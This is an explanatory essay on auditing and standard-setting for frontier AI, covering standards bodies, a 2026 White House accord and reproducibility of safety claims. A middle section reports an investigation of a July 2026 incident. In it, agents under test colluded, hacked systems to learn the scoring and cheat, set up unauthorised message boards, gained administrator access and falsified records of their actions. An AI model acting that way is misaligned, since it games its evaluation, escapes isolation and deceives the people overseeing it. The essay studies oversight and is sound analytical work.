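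People outside the committee find the work harder to follow. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained about the lack of transparency in writing the standards for the AI Act. The European Ombudsman decided the complaint on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration but urging the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

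The number of people needed depends on the decision. A few skilled engineers can check whether a hacking exercise has a hidden shortcut, but a decision on acceptable risk needs many more people and can reasonably take longer.

A technical group can also make a choice about values without noticing. At the panel in India, an audience member asked about bias across the country's languages, and Etienne Chaponniere of Qualcomm replied that safety tests need to be reusable in many languages, according to Digital Watch. A small group of English-speaking engineers might publish a good test within weeks but never find out that a model refuses dangerous requests in English and answers them in Hindi. A committee with Indian members would be more likely to check how the model responds in Hindi.

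One compromise is to let a small group publish a test immediately and then give everyone a fixed period to object. A wider committee could withdraw the test. Some faulty tests would be in use for a few months, which is tolerable if it keeps tests current. But this would be a poor way to set the limit on acceptable risk, because a company could release a model under a lenient limit before anyone had objected.

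### A record of keeping up

Outsiders can't easily tell how well a standards body is doing. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards, and no public datasets on who adopts them. To show that it was keeping up, a body could publish three dates for each test: when someone first showed that the test was inadequate, when the body agreed, and when a replacement took effect. It could also list the models that developers released in between.

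METR's experience gives a rough idea of how quickly a test can be replaced. It reported results from harder tasks about six months after warning that its old ones could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR has no national members to consult, so most of that time probably went into creating and running the tasks. Any time beyond six months that a standards body takes to replace a similar test is therefore a rough measure of the delay its procedures add, which would be small if the work took eight months and large if it took three years.

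The number of revisions alone is a poor measure of how well a standard keeps up, because a body could revise it often and weaken it every time. A record of revisions should therefore note whether each change made the requirement stricter, looser or clearer, and who asked for it. Suppose one body revises its standard once in three years, replacing a test four months after researchers find a flaw. Another makes six revisions in the same period but leaves a saturated test in place for 20 months, while developers release a dozen models relying on it. The first body has kept up better, despite making fewer revisions.

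## Whether outside auditors can judge safety without an agreed standard

Even if a standards body keeps a test up to date, the test is useful only if someone competent applies it. Six large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 but have not agreed what the auditors should check.

Even without an outside standard, an auditor can check whether a developer kept to its own policy. The auditor needs the policy, the test records, the release decisions and enough access to confirm that the records are genuine. But the audit can only be as demanding as the policy, and an auditor will struggle to tell whether a developer has broken a promise to act "where appropriate".

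An auditor can also check a developer against a common standard. This requires criteria definite enough for different assessors to apply in the same way, and usually a body that accredits the assessors. ISO/IEC 42001 is such a standard for how companies manage AI, but it has no criterion for whether a particular model is safe.

To judge whether a model is safe, auditors need the model itself, time to draw out its abilities, and information about its safeguards and who will use it. They also need a criterion for how much risk is acceptable, and if nobody provides one, they have to choose their own.

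In the earlier example of two developers, the result of an audit depends on what the auditor is asked. On a cautious estimate, 17 per cent of novices could break into a small company's network with either developer's model. Developer A's policy allows 10 per cent and developer B's allows 20, so an auditor checking each model against its developer's own policy would fail A's and pass B's. Both models would fail under a common standard with a limit of 15 per cent. An auditor asked only whether the models were safe could defend either answer.

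### The deadline of 31 December 2026

The promise to hire auditors comes from the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The accord describes four layers of protection, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company sets up internal controls on its models, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and a committee of independent board members oversees the whole process.

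The accord had no dates, but the White House's AI task force agreed dates with the companies on 3 December and published them that evening, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company should announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

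The auditor's job is unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working, which is close to checking the company against its own policy. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the auditor "monitor model safety", which could mean judging the models themselves. Neither description includes a standard for passing. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the controls have to cover "critical areas" that nobody has defined. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that day.

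The companies' deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before their deadline for settling the internal standards that the auditors will presumably check. An auditor who arrives early could warn a company that a planned control can't be verified. But an auditor who helps to design a control will later be auditing their own work. For this reason, American law bars the auditors of listed companies from designing their clients' financial information systems.

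Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no mechanism to enforce it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would decide who is qualified to audit a developer, may not exist when the first auditors start work.

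### What outsiders learned about the July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case because outsiders examined it in detail. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with many agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated with each other and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

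Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to answer, such as which models took part, the order of events and whether the agents hid their actions. These are questions of fact, so the investigators could answer them without a safety standard. They did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went or whether the planned remedies were good enough. Those questions are closer to what a customer or regulator would want an auditor to answer, and a standard would help most in answering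 them.

The findings depended heavily on what OpenAI supplied. The investigators had planned to stay for two days. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, and they revised their report significantly. If they had stopped after the planned two days, their conclusions would have been less complete, and they might not have known it.

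OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Any auditor who needs a company's permission for access faces similar pressure.

No one could read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on one of the models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. METR wants outsiders to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data in a full investigation of causes, according to The Decoder's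 *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Which rule the conduct broke

It is surprisingly hard to name a safety standard that OpenAI plainly breached.

| Rule or commitment | Whether the conduct in July breached it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Unclear. The standard covers how a company manages AI, and OpenAI's certificate may not have covered research |
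| EU Code of Practice | Disputed. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, but the AI Act exempts research |
| California's SB 53 | Arguable. A developer has to follow its own safety framework, which must cover internal use, but the law requires reports of only some incidents |
| California's law on computer access and fraud | A class action alleges that it did |
| The White House accord | It would have, but the companies signed it two months later |

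SB 53 defines a reportable loss of control narrowly, but the definition still leaves much room for interpretation. METR found that agents had worked on falsifying the records of their actions and had succeeded on a small scale. The law excludes deception in a test meant to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so this deception arguably counts. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, but the law sets no threshold for this, so competent lawyers could disagree about whether the incident was reportable.

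The clearest rule is an ordinary law against unauthorised access to computers, which doesn't depend on any agreement about AI. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in the class action also argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse OpenAI. But a law like this applies after the damage and gives an auditor little guidance on which precautions to look for.

The accord now requires companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links this wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. This is some evidence that rules can develop from specific cases, though this rule states only the required result and leaves the method to the companies.

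### What an auditor could have found beforehand

Warning signs appeared before July. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the company's models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI also reported that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, eleven days before the test runs began. Duball cites a New York Times account that staff had raised security concerns months earlier and that the company had ignored them.

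An auditor with access to the training records and the staff could probably have found at least the message boards, though it is easy to overestimate in hindsight how clear the signs were. The auditor could also have tested whether the agents were isolated by leaving a harmless message in one agent's workspace and checking whether another agent could read it. If a rule had required that agents in separate tests be unable to communicate, the auditor could easily have reported a failure. Without such a rule, the auditor would have had to persuade OpenAI that the agents' odd habit was a serious fault.

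METR had assessed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in February and March. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, it found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without the company's permission. The agents did not have the means to withstand a determined effort to shut them down. Outsiders had identified roughly the right danger four months before the incident, but their finding did not prevent it. An agreed standard might have helped by specifying what a company must do after such a finding, and by when.

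### A board to write and update audit standards

In 2024, safety audits of AI were less developed than audits of its ethics and accountability. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing fixed audit standards was actively harmful, because several groups were already producing inconsistent standards that would soon be out of date. One of their examples was ChatGPT, which within a year gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and generate images. An audit standard written for the first version would have covered little of what changed.

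One proposal is for a permanent board that would develop audit methods and keep revising them. Auditors would examine the whole process of building a model, including its training data and the company's safety culture, because some faults can't be seen in the finished product. This wider scope would also make it harder for a company to use a narrow audit for "safety washing", which means appearing safe when it isn't.

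Manheim and colleagues compare this to financial accounting, where auditors see a company's internal books and keep them confidential, and independent bodies such as the US Financial Accounting Standards Board write common rules. The comparison is useful, but it omits that this board decides how companies must report their finances, while other bodies decide how auditors must check the reports. An AI board would have to do both jobs, and deciding what risk is acceptable is harder than deciding when a sale counts as revenue.

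Accounting also had auditors long before it had common standards. British law has required company audits since 1900, but the profession did not set up a committee to write common standards until around 1970, partly because of a scandal over a takeover. In 1967 the managers of AEI, an electrical company, forecast a profit of £10 million while resisting a takeover by its rival GEC. After GEC took over, AEI's accounts for the same year showed a loss of £4.5 million. Auditors attributed about £5 million of the difference to facts and £9.5 million to judgement. Audits were possible without common standards, but in a case like this most of the difference depended on who made the judgements.

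### What outsiders would need in order to check a claim

Auditors also need evidence that someone else can check. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies disclose the least about their most important claims. Researchers routinely publish the code and data behind an ordinary benchmark score, but a company may offer only a few paragraphs of summary to support the claim that its model is safe to release.

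The paper sets out what outsiders would need in order to evaluate five kinds of claim. The "reward model" in the second row is a model that scores another model's answers during training.

| Kind of claim | Example | What outsiders would need | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94 per cent of harmful requests in a named test | The requests, the scoring rules, the method of judging and the exact version of the model | The requests, the instructions to raters and the reason for the passing mark |
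| Better behaviour after training | Training reduced toxic answers by 80 per cent | The training settings, the reward model, the test software and the original model | The reward model and the test software |
| Red teaming | Outside testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | The testing procedure, the scope of the tests, and the threshold and reasons for it | The procedure and the reasons for the threshold |
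| Controllability | The model refuses 99 per cent of attempts to trick it | The attempts, the principles used in training, the scoring rules and the exact version | The attempts and the scoring rules |
| Overall risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, the method, the scoring criteria and the raters' qualifications | A clear method and access for independent testers |

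Publishing all safety evidence would sometimes be dangerous, since a good test of whether a model can help make biological weapons might help someone make one. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure. Evidence is public by default. If publishing it would create a serious risk, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine it instead. If they can't examine it either, the developer may describe its experience but can't use the evidence to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

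This last rule is the most useful part because it prevents a company from using secrecy to make a claim look stronger than the evidence others have seen. But NeurIPS, an academic conference, could enforce it only for papers submitted there, and developers can publish safety claims on their own websites. The paper's ranking of claims by reproducibility is also partly a judgement, and a perfectly reproducible refusal rate can still be a poor guide to harm.

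### Auditing first or writing the standard first

People who want to start auditing now think that standards will develop from the audits themselves. The Frontier Model Forum wants the science of evaluation, best practice and tools to develop in parallel with longer-term standards. METR's investigation partly supports this view. It produced a detailed account of how isolation can fail, which a committee could turn into requirements, and the investigators learned what access they would need next time.

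Critics reply that an auditor without a standard is selling approval that means nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology objected to a proposed federal framework, saying its third-party audits relied on methods that "do not yet exist". Without a standard, developers can also choose a lenient auditor. Suppose four auditors would accept novice success rates of up to 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent. A developer whose model has a rate of 17 per cent can hire the fourth, and the public sees only that an independent auditor approved the model. The other three then have a reason to raise their limits to win the next contract.

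One remedy is to supervise the auditors. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing* summarises a proposal to accredit AI auditors and create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. Congress created that board in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company audited by a leading accountancy firm. A supervisor could catch an auditor who skipped tests or hid a conflict of interest, but it would have more trouble disciplining one for choosing a limit of 20 per cent when no rule set a lower one.

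Auditors can reasonably start now on checking factual claims and whether a company follows its own policy, provided they publish the question they asked, the evidence they saw and what they could not examine. The critics' objection is much stronger against a general verdict that a model is safe.

An experiment could show how far auditors can be trusted without a standard. Researchers would give two auditors the same case files, some with planted faults, and keep them from conferring. Each auditor would report what happened, whether the company kept its policy and whether the model was safe to release. If they agreed on the facts but not on the verdicts, they would need a common limit to judge against. If they disagreed even on the facts, auditing methods would need work first.

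The raw agreement rate would be misleading if both auditors passed nearly everything. Suppose each passes 90 of 100 files and fails 10. If each chose at random, they would agree on about 82 files (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If only two of their failures were the same files, they would agree on 84, which is barely better than chance. The researchers should therefore look at how many failures the auditors share and how many of the planted faults each finds.

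No one has yet run this test on a frontier developer. METR and Redwood worked as one team, and OpenAI drew on their findings for its own report, so even the two accounts of the July incident are not independent. The six companies could start in 2027 by letting a second auditor examine the first auditor's evidence before seeing the first auditor's conclusions.
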